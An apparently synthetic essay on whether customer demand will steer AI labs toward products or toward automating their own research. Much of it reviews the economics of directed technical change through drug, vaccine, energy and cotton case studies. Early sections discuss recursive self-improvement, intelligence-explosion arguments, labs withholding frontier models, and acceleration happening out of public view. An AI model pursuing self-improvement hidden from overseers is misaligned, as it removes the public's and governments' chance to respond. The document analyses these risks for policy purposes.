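# Will market demand steer whether AI labs automate their own research?

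## The choice an AI lab faces

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They earn money by selling the use of these models to the public and to other businesses. They also use the models in-house to help build the next ones, including by writing code and running experiments. A lab can aim its effort at products that customers buy or at doing its own research with less human labour, and the balance affects how soon AI development might run largely without people. Economists have long studied how profit steers invention in other industries, and their work bears on whether market demand will settle this balance too.

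The two aims compete most visibly for computing power, because a chip answering a customer's question cannot train a new model at the same time. In April 2026 Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* that Anthropic had capped customers' usage during peak hours, and that OpenAI had responded by saying it would double its own limits. A source told Axios that Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours to save money. Buying enough chips to end the shortage is dangerous, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too many and that the bill would bankrupt the company if demand then fell short.

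Suppose a lab gets a thousand more chips for a month. It could serve more customers with its current model. It could train its next model to do something customers have asked for, such as preparing tax returns. Or it could give the chips to its researchers for experiments or for running AI agents that do part of the researchers' work. Staff time involves the same choice, because an engineer who spends the month writing practice exercises about tax law is not building research tools.

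### Which skills to train, and where to run the model

This choice involves two decisions that people often confuse. A lab decides which skills to train into a model and, once the model exists, where to run it.

AI labs must pay separately for each skill they give their models, at least in part. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought researchers, forecasters and policy experts together to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported the view that doing a real-world task well might require large volumes of data about that task. A lab has plenty of such data about AI research, because its staff produce it every day, but far less about running a hospital ward or a warehouse. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the industry has already chosen,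 converging on coding and AI research after once defining itself by the search for general intelligence. The essay opens with a warning that its claims are bombastic, so it is better evidence of how some observers see the labs than of what the labs do.

An AI lab must decide whether to run its trained models for customers or for its own work. Running a trained model is called inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs keep public accounts of their compute, and they sort the workloads into research and development, external inference (for customers), internal inference (for the lab) and monitoring. Internal inference, experiments and training together make up the lab's research compute.

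Labs are now debating whether to release their strongest models, for reasons that have little to do with profit. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that the strongest models inside their companies are safe to release, and that staff are discussing keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A lab that withholds a model on safety grounds can still run it for its own researchers, so a decision that looks cautious from outside could leave more compute for automating research. Labs might also withhold models for commercial reasons. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* describes labs that might stop selling their best models to other software companies and keep them for their own products. Customers would then benefit from those models only through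 the lab's own applications.

Coding shows why it helps to consider the decisions separately. Programmers pay for models that write good code, and a lab's own engineers need the same skill to build the next model. A lab that trained a model to code only to please customers would still end up with a tool that speeds up its research. A lab could also train a model to design experiments for its own research, then sell it to universities and drug companies. So the skills a lab trains don't show how it plans to use them, nor does the split of its compute show which skills it wants. In any case, a lab's researchers often start working with new models before the public can, according to Toner and colleagues.

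### Automation, self-improvement and acceleration

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. It includes collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, writing and debugging code, running experiments, and deciding which experiments get compute. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. A narrower definition is more useful for asking what a lab will do with its staff. Under this definition, AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do AI R&D in place of human staff.

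An AI lab can automate its research to different degrees. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants an automated researcher by March 2028. ABC News, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), reported these plans alongside Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Partial automation may speed up research as a whole less than it speeds up the automated tasks. If AI writes all the code but people still have to think of every new line of research, progress is limited by how fast they can do so.

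A lab may also be able to automate its research and choose not to. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. They add that slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing the research after that point. A lab's preference for spending its compute elsewhere could have the same effect.

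Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has a less settled meaning. ABC News found that some leading companies use the term whenever AI gives any feedback on improving a model, and others only when AI does the improving fully autonomously. In the press, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used it in May 2026 for AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, while Fortune (2026) used it in June for AI systems that design, build and train their successors by themselves. Nobody has achieved RSI in the strictest sense, and the loosest sense would cover almost every technology, since Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost every technology has contributed to its own improvement. Here RSI means a process in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems are then better at improving AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might pass from human-level to far greater ability, holds that weak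 loops of this kind are arguably running already, with people still taking part.

None of these definitions requires progress to keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. The condition about inputs matters because labs have been adding chips and staff rapidly, and a lab that doubles both may well progress faster without any help from a feedback loop. To tell whether a feedback loop is causing the acceleration, one would have to imagine freezing the headcount and the chips and ask whether progress would still speed up.

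The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones in turn, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

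Cunningham and colleagues rightly reject the "unquestionably". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the simplest version of the loop. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose one round of discoveries doubles the number of AI researchers a lab can run. If the next round takes three times as much research, the doubled workforce needs 50% longer to finish it, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If the next round takes only one and a half times as much research, the workforce finishes in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also puts the dividing line where the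 gains from each round balance the growing difficulty of the research, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

Evidence from other industries supports the slower case. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI research could be an exception, but fully automating it would not be enough to make it one.

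Besides running short of ideas, AI researchers could run short of the chips they need to test them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines the objection that a million AI researchers would be of little use if they had to wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the results inconclusive. Epoch AI adds that a lab's methods for dividing research among AI workers may not keep up with their fast-growing number. *From AGI to ASI* raises two further obstacles. Labs may be unable to evaluate new systems well enough and fast enough to guide the next round of development, and the manufacture of better chips cannot speed up without limit. The experts at the Georgetown workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate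 or to plateau.

### Two simple answers

Whether the pursuit of profit brings RSI closer or pushes it away has two simple answers, which contradict each other.

On one view, customer demand delays RSI by drawing labs toward products. Customers want help with accounts, contracts, software, sales and thousands of other jobs, and hardly any want AI research. A lab that follows their money will put its chips and staff into serving them and training the skills they ask for, and will automate its own research later than it could have. The economic case for this view is that research is worth less than it seems. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that R&D spending has driven only 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would hasten an economic transformation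 but might not produce one on its own, whereas automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Both findings concern whole economies, though. A lab's managers care about what the lab can charge for and keep, and an advance that adds little to national income could still be worth a great deal to the company that has it first.

The opposing view is that research automation is the most profitable thing a lab can build, because it would make every later product better or cheaper and leave competitors behind. Anthropic's filing for a public share offering gives this view some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement (RSI), and interprets the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without RSI. This is a commentator's summary, however,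 and a company raising money from investors has reason to present its largest ambition as a necessity. OpenAI has been more guarded in public, writing that rapid RSI is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Toner and colleagues expect competition to override such reservations and push developers to automate as fast as they can.

Economists have a theory for this kind of dispute, called directed technical change, which describes how profit affects the division of research effort between technologies, but they have barely applied it to this one. Cunningham and colleagues leave to future work both that application and the question of how labs decide to automate.

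Whether labs put products or research first affects how much warning society would get. If products came first, the public would see AI systems become better at ordinary work while AI research was still speeding up, and governments could respond to the changes in offices, schools and labour markets. If research came first, Toner and colleagues warn, an enormous acceleration could take place in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the labs. The gap between the labs' internal models and those on sale could grow, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that sudden jumps in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Reed doubts that the world would be taken so completely by surprise, because a "datacenter of geniuses" cut off from the economy would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. If systems good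 at AI research did need fresh data and long practice before they could do much else, the effects would lag behind the acceleration. Governments could use that lag only if they knew the acceleration had begun, and Toner and colleagues found that almost everything outsiders now know about the automation of AI research comes from what the companies choose to release.

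## How profit can steer the direction of invention

The economic theory of what steers invention began with *The Theory of Wages* (1932), in which the British economist John Hicks asked why so many inventions save labour. He answered that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and that people invent ways to use less of whatever has become expensive. If wages rise faster than the price of machinery, inventors will look for machines that do the work of people. Economists call this idea induced innovation.

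A rise in wages can also lead producers to adopt existing technology without inventing anything new. A farmer whose labourers have become expensive, for example, can buy a reaping machine that the local dealer already stocks. Hicks later admitted that he had left it "rather obscure" whether he meant new inventions or a switch between known methods. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*, trace much of the later confusion to his original wording. The distinction is also hard to draw in practice. A factory rarely has detailed plans for methods it has never used, so switching to one often takes research.

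### Why a firm would care which cost it cuts

The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm has no reason to prefer saving one input over another. A competitive firm hires workers until the last one adds only as much revenue as he or she costs, and it buys machines up to the same point. The last dollar spent on either input therefore brings in a dollar of revenue, so neither is more expensive for what it adds. If wages rise, the firm will welcome any invention that lowers its total costs, whether it saves labour or machinery. Thirtle and Ruttan think the disagreement was partly about words. Salter treated every design that engineers could work out from existing knowledge as already available, so he regarded much of what other economists called invention as a choice among existing methods.

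In 1964 Charles Kennedy showed how a firm that cares only about total cost could still develop ways to use less of the more expensive input. He assumed that a firm can make only so much improvement in a given period, so faster progress in saving labour means slower progress in saving capital. The best achievable combinations of the two form an "innovation possibility frontier", and the firm picks the one that cuts its total cost most.

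Suppose a glassworks spends $70 on labour and $30 on energy for each crate of bottles, and its engineers have time for only one of three redesigns.

| Redesign | Cut in labour | Cut in energy | Saving per crate at first | Saving per crate after energy doubles in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1% | $4.50 | $4.80 |
| B | 4% | 4% | $4.00 | $5.20 |
| C | 1% | 6% | $2.50 | $4.30 |

At first the engineers should choose A. If the price of energy then doubles and the glassworks can't yet use less of it, energy rises from 30% of its costs to 46%. Each one percent cut in energy use then saves more money, so the engineers should choose B. This answers Salter's objection, because the managers want the largest saving in dollars and need no special wish to save energy.

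The general rule weights each improvement by the input's share of total cost:

percentage cut in total cost = (labour's share × percentage cut in labour) + (energy's share × percentage cut in energy)

Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, applies this rule to a smooth frontier of possible redesigns. The firm shifts its effort toward saving labour until a little more labour saving, weighted by labour's share of cost, is worth only as much as the energy saving it would give up.

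But a higher price doesn't always mean a larger share of cost. If the glassworks could cut its energy use by 60% as soon as the price doubled, perhaps by hiring more people, it would spend only $24 on energy for each crate. Its engineers would then have less reason to save energy than before the price rise. So Hicks's prediction holds only when firms can't easily replace the more expensive input with something else. Hans Binswanger, an agricultural economist, later added that a firm planning its research should consider everything it expects to spend on an input, giving less weight to later spending, because an invention keeps saving money long after the research ends.

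The size of a cost might also affect how easily engineers can reduce it. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, passes on the suggestion that an input making up 70 or 80% of total cost offers "a larger target to shoot at". If so, a large cost would attract more research and also be easier to reduce. Solow found it "depressing" to think how hard it would be to get evidence on any of these questions.

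Kennedy's account had serious gaps. The firms in it get their improvements without paying for research, and ten years of saving labour don't make the next saving any harder to find. The political theorist Jon Elster complained that Kennedy had assumed "maximisation without a maximiser", because Kennedy never explained how a businessman would find the frontier or move along it.

Economists in the 1960s didn't know how to add inventors who work for profit to their models, though this was the obvious fix. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains that they were used to modelling small firms that take market prices as given. If such a firm doubled its workers, its machines and the quality of its technology, its output would more than double, so it would always gain by growing and the model would have no solution. Economists solved this problem around 1990 by modelling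 inventors as monopolists.

### Following the buyers

Hicks and Kennedy focused on the inputs that firms pay for. Jacob Schmookler, in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), looked instead at what buyers want. He found that inventions of capital goods, such as railway equipment, were closely associated with investment in the industries that used them. He concluded that inventors largely work on what people are spending money on, a view that became known as demand pull.

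Thirtle and Ruttan describe demand pull as a chain of derived demand, which is demand for an input that comes from demand for what it helps to make. People want goods, so manufacturers want better products and better ways of making them. Manufacturers therefore want research, and researchers want the scientific knowledge that would help them do it. On this view, consumer demand provides some of the support for even quite abstract science.

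In 1979, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg argued that many of the studies cited as evidence for demand pull had never defined demand carefully. If any need counts as demand, including the need for a cure for every disease, a historian can find demand behind every successful invention. Those needs existed for centuries before anyone met them, so they can't explain why an invention came when it did.

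Demand for an invention doesn't produce the science it requires. Rosenberg argued that knowledge grows partly by its own logic, which makes some inventions cheap and others impossible, however much buyers would pay. For example, mathematical modelling showed that there was only one practical way to make the contact process for sulphuric acid work, which saved chemists a great deal of expensive trial and error.

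Two groups of American studies disagreed about how much need and science contribute to invention, partly because they covered different lengths of time. The Defense Department traced the research behind 20 major weapons systems back about 20 years and concluded that military need had motivated most of it. Studies for the National Science Foundation went back much further and found that science had played a far larger part. A short history tends to favour need because it begins after much of the basic science was done.

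F. M. Scherer tested both explanations, demand and science, together statistically. He confirmed Schmookler's result for capital goods but found a considerably weaker link between demand and invention for industrial materials. His predictions also improved when he accounted for how much knowledge each industry could draw on. Thirtle and Ruttan, who knew of no other study that had tested both explanations together, kept the demand-pull theory and thought it was a mistake to set demand against science. They were right, since buyers can influence what inventors attempt even though existing knowledge limits the results.

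### Acemoglu's model

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined prices, market size and the inventor's profit in a model he first published in 1998. He generalized it in *Directed Technical Change* (2002), whose title became the usual name for the theory.

Imagine an economy with two goods, one made by university graduates and the other by workers without degrees. Each group uses its own kinds of machine, such as design software for the graduates and power tools for the other workers. Whoever invents a new machine has a monopoly on it and rents it out at a fixed markup over the cost of making it.

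The inventor's profit therefore depends on how many machines he or she can rent out. More workers of the right kind means more customers. A higher price for the good those workers make also helps, because their employers can then afford to give each of them more equipment. Comparing the two fields, Acemoglu derives a short formula:

relative profit = (relative price of the goods)^(1/β) × (relative number of workers)

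Here β is the workers' share of the cost of making each good. If wages are two-thirds of the cost, the exponent on the price is 1.5. A 10% higher price for a good then raises the profit from inventing machines to make it by about 15%, while a 10% increase in the number of workers raises that profit by 10%.

The first part of the formula is the price effect, which draws invention toward goods and inputs that are scarce and therefore expensive. This is a new form of Hicks's idea. The second part is the market-size effect, which draws invention toward uses with more buyers or more spending. The economists who followed Hicks had left this effect out of their models, although it is close to Schmookler's idea.

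These effects often work against each other. Suppose the number of graduates doubles while the number of other workers stays the same. Inventors of machines for graduates have twice as many potential customers. But the graduates also produce more, which lowers the price of their good, so each graduate buys fewer machines.

Whether inventors gain or lose overall depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how readily the economy can use one group of workers in place of the other. An elasticity of 2 means that when graduates become 1% cheaper relative to other workers, employers use 2% more of them relative to other workers. The easier the substitution, the less the price has to fall before buyers take all the extra output. In Acemoglu's model, with technology held fixed for the moment, the fall in price multiplies relative profit by the relative number of workers raised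 to the power −1/σ. The larger market multiplies it by the relative number of workers itself. Putting the two together gives:

change in relative profit = (change in relative number of workers)^(1 − 1/σ)

When σ is above one, the power is positive, so a larger group of workers attracts more invention. When σ is below one, the power is negative and the scarcer group attracts more. When σ equals one, the effects cancel out.

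If the elasticity is 2 and wages remain two-thirds of cost, doubling the number of graduates lowers the relative price of their good by about 21%. That alone would reduce the relative profit from inventing graduate machines by 29%. But the machines also have twice as many customers, so relative profit ends up 41% higher (0.707 × 2 ≈ 1.41), and inventors move into graduate machines.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy has much less use for the extra graduates, and the relative price of their good falls by 60%. That alone would cut relative profit to a quarter of its earlier level, but the number of customers doubles, so relative profit falls by half (0.25 × 2 = 0.5). Inventors now earn more by making machines for workers without degrees, whose output has become scarce and expensive.

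AI could push a whole economy across this threshold. Trammell and Korinek point out that today's machines and workers mostly complement each other, with an elasticity no higher than one. Machines accumulate as the economy grows while the number of workers does not, so labour is the bottleneck, and technologies that make workers more productive are the most profitable. If AI made machines a close enough substitute for people, the elasticity would rise above one and inventors would earn more by improving the machines.

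One field's advantage over another is temporary. As graduates get better machines, they produce still more, which further lowers the price of their good and makes the next invention less profitable. When the elasticity is 2, the variety of graduate machines has to double relative to the other kind before both fields are equally profitable again.

### How past research affects the next invention

That last calculation assumes that a scientist can invent a new machine as easily in one field as in the other. In practice, researchers in a field with a long history have better tools, more data and more colleagues to learn from. Economists use the term path dependence for cases like this, where past research in a field makes further research there easier.

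Acemoglu measures path dependence on a scale from zero to one, written δ. At zero, discoveries in either field help researchers in both fields equally. At one, they help only researchers in the same field. If δ is 0.25, a scientist in a field with twice as many past inventions produces about 19% more new ones. In the long run, the balance between the technologies follows this rule:

change in relative technology = (change in relative number of workers)^((σ − 1)/(1 − δσ))

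With an elasticity of 2 and no path dependence (δ = 0), doubling the number of graduates eventually doubles the relative variety of machines for them. If δ is 0.25, the same doubling of graduates eventually quadruples it. Even modest path dependence can turn a moderate change in the market into a large change in technology.

If δ multiplied by σ is greater than one, the model no longer settles at a balance between the fields. With an elasticity σ of 2, this happens when δ is above 0.5. Research in the leading field then gets easier faster than its product loses value, so inventors keep moving into that field until nearly all research takes place there. A field could win this way mostly because it started ahead. Acemoglu wrote in 2001 that the available data were not enough to tell how strong path dependence is, although studies of patent citations suggested there is at least some.

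Path dependence can also arise without deliberate research. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that firms get better at the methods they use, and perhaps at similar ones, but not at every possible method. Workers in a warehouse that uses forklifts get better at using them but learn little about handcarts. Acemoglu accepts that this happens but doubts it can be the main source of progress, given how much companies and governments spend on research.

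Acemoglu built his model partly to explain a puzzle about American wages. The supply of college graduates grew rapidly in the 1970s, and their pay advantage over other workers first fell, as expected, but then rose sharply in the 1980s. The model can produce this pattern. With an elasticity of 2 and a δ of 0.25, doubling the number of graduates lowers their relative wage by 29% while technology stays the same. Once inventors have responded to the larger market, the relative wage ends up 41% above its starting level.

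A rival explanation, going back to Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, is that skilled people are better at taking up new technologies, so any burst of innovation raises demand for them. Acemoglu replies that many earlier inventions, including weaving machines and the assembly line, replaced skilled workers. He suggests that inventors in the early 19th century had good reason to replace skilled workers because the supply of unskilled labour in British cities was growing fast. His theory can explain both periods, but this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because he designed the theory with the recent wage figures in mind and it fits them only if the elasticity is high enough. Studies of medicine and energy offer more direct tests.

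### When profit leads research the wrong way

An inventor can make money in a field that is not the best one for society. In 2023 Acemoglu extended his model to estimate how far apart the profitable direction and the best direction might be. He focused on harms to other people and differences in markups as causes of the gap.

Fossil fuels are the clearest case of harm to others. If nobody charges a power company for the damage its emissions do, inventors will put too much effort into burning fuel and too little into replacing it. Automation is a less obvious case. People who lose their jobs to machines often earn less in their next job, and neither the inventor nor the buyer of the machine bears that loss. Acemoglu put this harm at about 7% of the automation technology's benefit. He calculated that the best ratio of automation to other technology was 18% lower than the one the market produced,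 because inventors respond strongly to small differences in profit and path dependence strengthens their response. The cost to society was modest, at about 1% of consumption.

Markups can steer invention because an inventor earns the gap between price and cost, regardless of how much the invention helps its users. Acemoglu roughly estimates that in American health care, firms working on prevention charge 46% above cost, while firms selling treatments to people already ill charge 170% above cost. With those markups, a company choosing between preventing a disease and treating it would have a strong reason to choose treatment, even if prevention did more good per dollar.

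Researchers' enthusiasms can also distort the direction of invention. Acemoglu suggests that many people in computing especially admire programs that match human performance, and that this draws effort toward automation and away from tools that help people work. He left such effects out of his estimates because outsiders can't easily tell whether a popular line of research is a fad or a good bet.

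### When the theory applies

Profit can steer invention only if the people who choose the research care about profit. Governments fund much research for other reasons, and not always for the public good. The economist Joel Guttman found that a model in which interest groups voted for the research that would benefit them could explain how the United States divided its public money for agricultural research in 1969. Under such a system, a farm product with a large market could receive little research money if its growers had little political influence. Company researchers may also have their own aims, and a theory based on profit will predict their work only as far as their managers can direct it.

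Inventors must also have a choice between directions. If only one method is workable, as with the contact process, higher prices may speed up the work but can't change its direction. The choice also disappears if the same research serves both markets equally well. Solow warned against assuming that an improvement in one input will save only that input. Better training for glassworkers, for example, could save energy because fewer broken bottles would have to be remelted. The more that work in one direction advances the other, the less it matters which pays better.

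Finally, inventors must be able to keep some of the value they create, a share economists call appropriability. Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti modelled a world in which rich countries do all the research and poor countries copy the results without paying. Acemoglu explains that inventors in this world design machines only for the highly skilled workforces of rich countries, because people elsewhere bring them no profit, however many could use something simpler. Inventors can also profit without selling their inventions. A manufacturer that finds a cheaper way to make its own product can keep the method secret and earn more on every unit it sells, even though no customer asked for the method.

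## How strongly demand has steered research in other industries

In the most convincing studies of how demand affects research, economists measure how research responded to a change in demand that inventors did not cause, caused instead by something like an ageing population or a distant war. Comparing sales with inventions isn't enough, because a good invention, such as a drug that works well, creates some of its own sales.

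### New drugs and older patients

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ages of each drug category's users to calculate how much its market would have grown or shrunk over 30 years if only the number and incomes of people of each age had changed. As American baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that young people take shrank, and companies brought out fewer of those drugs and more for the middle-aged.

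When a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4%. For drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before, the increase was 4 to 6%. The potential market counts only people and their incomes, though, and Acemoglu and Linn found in other data that actual spending grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential market. New drugs therefore increased roughly in proportion to spending, an elasticity of about one.

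Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimate that the elasticity of new drugs with respect to market size is only about 0.25. This means that doubling the market for a class of drugs would bring about 19% more new drugs, whereas an elasticity of one would bring twice as many. Dubois and colleagues measured the market by what patients, insurers and governments were willing to spend during a patent's lifetime. Acemoglu and Linn had to convert from potential to actual spending to get their estimate, so the lower estimate is probably safer. Both studies count drugs without measuring how good they are, and Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that the extra drugs a larger market attracts may be less useful than the rest.

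Drug companies began developing drugs before their future customers had grown old. The number of drugs with new active ingredients depended most on the size of the market at the time and five years later. A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years from research to approval, so Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies began work 10 to 20 years ahead of the demand. Anyone can predict roughly how many 60-year-olds there will be in 15 years, but few industries can forecast their customers so reliably.

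### Vaccines that were already on the shelf

A sudden change in demand shows the delay more clearly. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that manufacturers had not expected and that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared the diseases these policies affected with up to 26 others.

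Before the policies, companies started about one clinical trial (a test in humans) every two years for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 or 1.3 trials a year, beginning about a year after each one took effect. Approvals did not change for the first six years, but then regulators began to approve an extra 0.3 to 0.4 vaccines a year for each disease. Finkelstein credits the 1993 flu policy with a nasal spray approved in 2003, the first new flu vaccine since 1978.

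The response was large as a percentage but small in dollars. Manufacturers expected the hepatitis B policy to bring in $518 million more a year and the flu policy $98 million, while an extra trial cost them about $16 million. Finkelstein calculates that they spent about 6 cents more on research for each extra dollar of annual revenue. Some of that research was of little use to anyone but the manufacturers, because good hepatitis B vaccines already existed and a company that developed another would mostly take sales from its rivals.

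Finkelstein also looked for an effect on earlier stages of research, but found no detectable increase in animal tests or patent filings, even when she allowed for delays of up to ten years. She suggests that manufacturers had shelved vaccines that seemed to work but would not have been profitable, and that the new policies made some of these worth finishing. People in the industry told her that such shelving was routine. Nearly all the new trials in the first three years also came from companies that already sold a vaccine, which were the most likely to have shelved projects. She could have missed a small effect, since her data on animal tests were poor and vaccine researchers patent relatively few of their discoveries.

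Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found the same gap between development and discovery in a much larger market. They studied Medicare Part D, which helps older Americans pay for prescription drugs. In the ten years after it began, its changes to the drug market had no detectable effect on biomedical research. If scientists don't respond to the market, the discoveries available to drug companies in later decades may have little to do with what patients then need.

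Demand probably influences earlier stages of research when companies can count on it to last. Acemoglu and Linn found that larger markets led to more drugs with new active ingredients, and the companies they studied could plan around decades of predictable population ageing. By contrast, a later government could have reversed any of the vaccine policies. Finkelstein suggests that this uncertainty discouraged manufacturers from starting projects that would take 15 years to pay off.

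### Energy prices and the supply of ideas

Energy research responded quickly to the oil crisis of 1973. American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how much energy prices drove energy inventions. In a later review, *Lessons From Patents* (2003), he reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across 11 energy technologies. If energy prices doubled and stayed there, these technologies' share of American patents would eventually rise by about 28%, with more than half of the increase coming within five years.

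Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s. Popp argues that inventors had used up the best ideas. Later inventors cited newer energy patents less often than older ones, which suggests that the newer patents gave them less to build on. Patenting fell under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its highest, so a loss of political interest does not explain the decline. When Popp replaced his measure of existing knowledge with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy research, so an analysis of demand alone can get even the direction of demand's effect wrong.

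Other studies of energy and pollution have found weaker effects. Popp cites Jaffe and Palmer's finding that American industries did 0.15% more research on pollution control for every 1% increase in their spending on pollution control, with no detectable change in patents. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied air conditioners sold by the retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980 the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Over the next decade its cost barely changed but its efficiency improved a great deal, which Acemoglu and Linn describe as a response to higher energy prices. But *Fueling the innovative process*, a study of car technology, notes that Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found energy prices had little effect on the overall pace of progress. As energy prices rose, shops offered more of the efficient models that manufacturers already knew how to make.

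Demand can also change what inventors try to improve. Before 1990, American law required most new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, since nobody would have paid for a scrubber that removed 95%. The 1990 Clean Air Act replaced this rule with permits that companies could trade, so a power station could save money by removing more. Popp found that inventors then filed fewer scrubber patents, but their scrubbers began to remove more sulphur.

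A weakness of Popp's main study is that all the inventors worked in one country and faced similar energy prices, so other changes in the 1970s could have influenced them too. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* by studying carmakers' patents across 80 countries. Because fuel taxes differ between countries and each carmaker sells in a different mix of countries, some carmakers' customers faced much higher fuel prices than others'. Those carmakers patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less technology for petrol and diesel engines.

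Aghion and colleagues also found the path dependence that Acemoglu's model allows for. Carmakers tended to keep inventing in whichever technology they had worked on before, and the research of nearby firms influenced them in a similar way. A company with decades of engine patents would therefore need a larger rise in fuel prices to shift its research toward batteries than one that had already begun working on them.

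Individual inventors are also hard to redirect. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, followed the people who patent electricity technologies and found that very few work on both clean and fossil energy. They estimate that if the price of natural gas rose by the full cost of the damage its carbon emissions do, clean energy patents would rise by about a third over the medium run, mostly because people already working on clean energy would patent more. If research grows mainly through the people already in a field, a government can speed it up by training more people to work in that field, as the paper recommends.

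Inventors can take a long time to respond fully to prices. Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2026) found in *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies* that inventors who work with scarce minerals respond more strongly over time, especially for battery minerals and rare earths.

### Cotton machinery in the American Civil War

The fastest response in any of these studies was in Victorian Britain. In 1860 British mills bought 77% of their cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, and the mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was dirty and had small seeds that clung to the fibres. Gins built for American cotton tended to cut the Indian fibres. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) used the war to test whether a change in the supply of an input can redirect invention.

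He identified three kinds of machine that dealt with the worst problems of Indian cotton. Gins remove the seeds, openers and scutchers loosen and clean the fibres, and carding machines can take out the remaining dirt. Before the war, these machines made up 4 to 6% of patents for preparing and spinning cotton. Their share passed 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Compared with 19 other kinds of spinning machinery, patents for the three rose to about three and a half times their pre-war level. The number that owners later paid to renew also rose, so inventors were not just filing trivial patents.

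Patents for carding machines increased soonest, since mills could fit many of the improvements to machines they already had. Dobson & Barlow, a leading manufacturer, received orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. Gins took longer because inventors often had to design a whole new machine. Dobson & Barlow had not made gins before the war, and it went through four designs in about four years. Hanlon estimates that mills lost 22% of the weight of Indian cotton as waste in 1862 and only 16 to 18% by 1866–68, though his method assumes that all the extra waste in 1862 came from Indian cotton.

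Prices provide a second test. As Indian cotton became more plentiful relative to American cotton, its relative price at first fell. From late 1862 the relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become relatively more plentiful, but their relative prices stayed low. Contemporaries thought these supplies too small to be worth designing machines for. This is Acemoglu's market-size effect, and the new machines made Indian cotton more valuable even though there was more of it.

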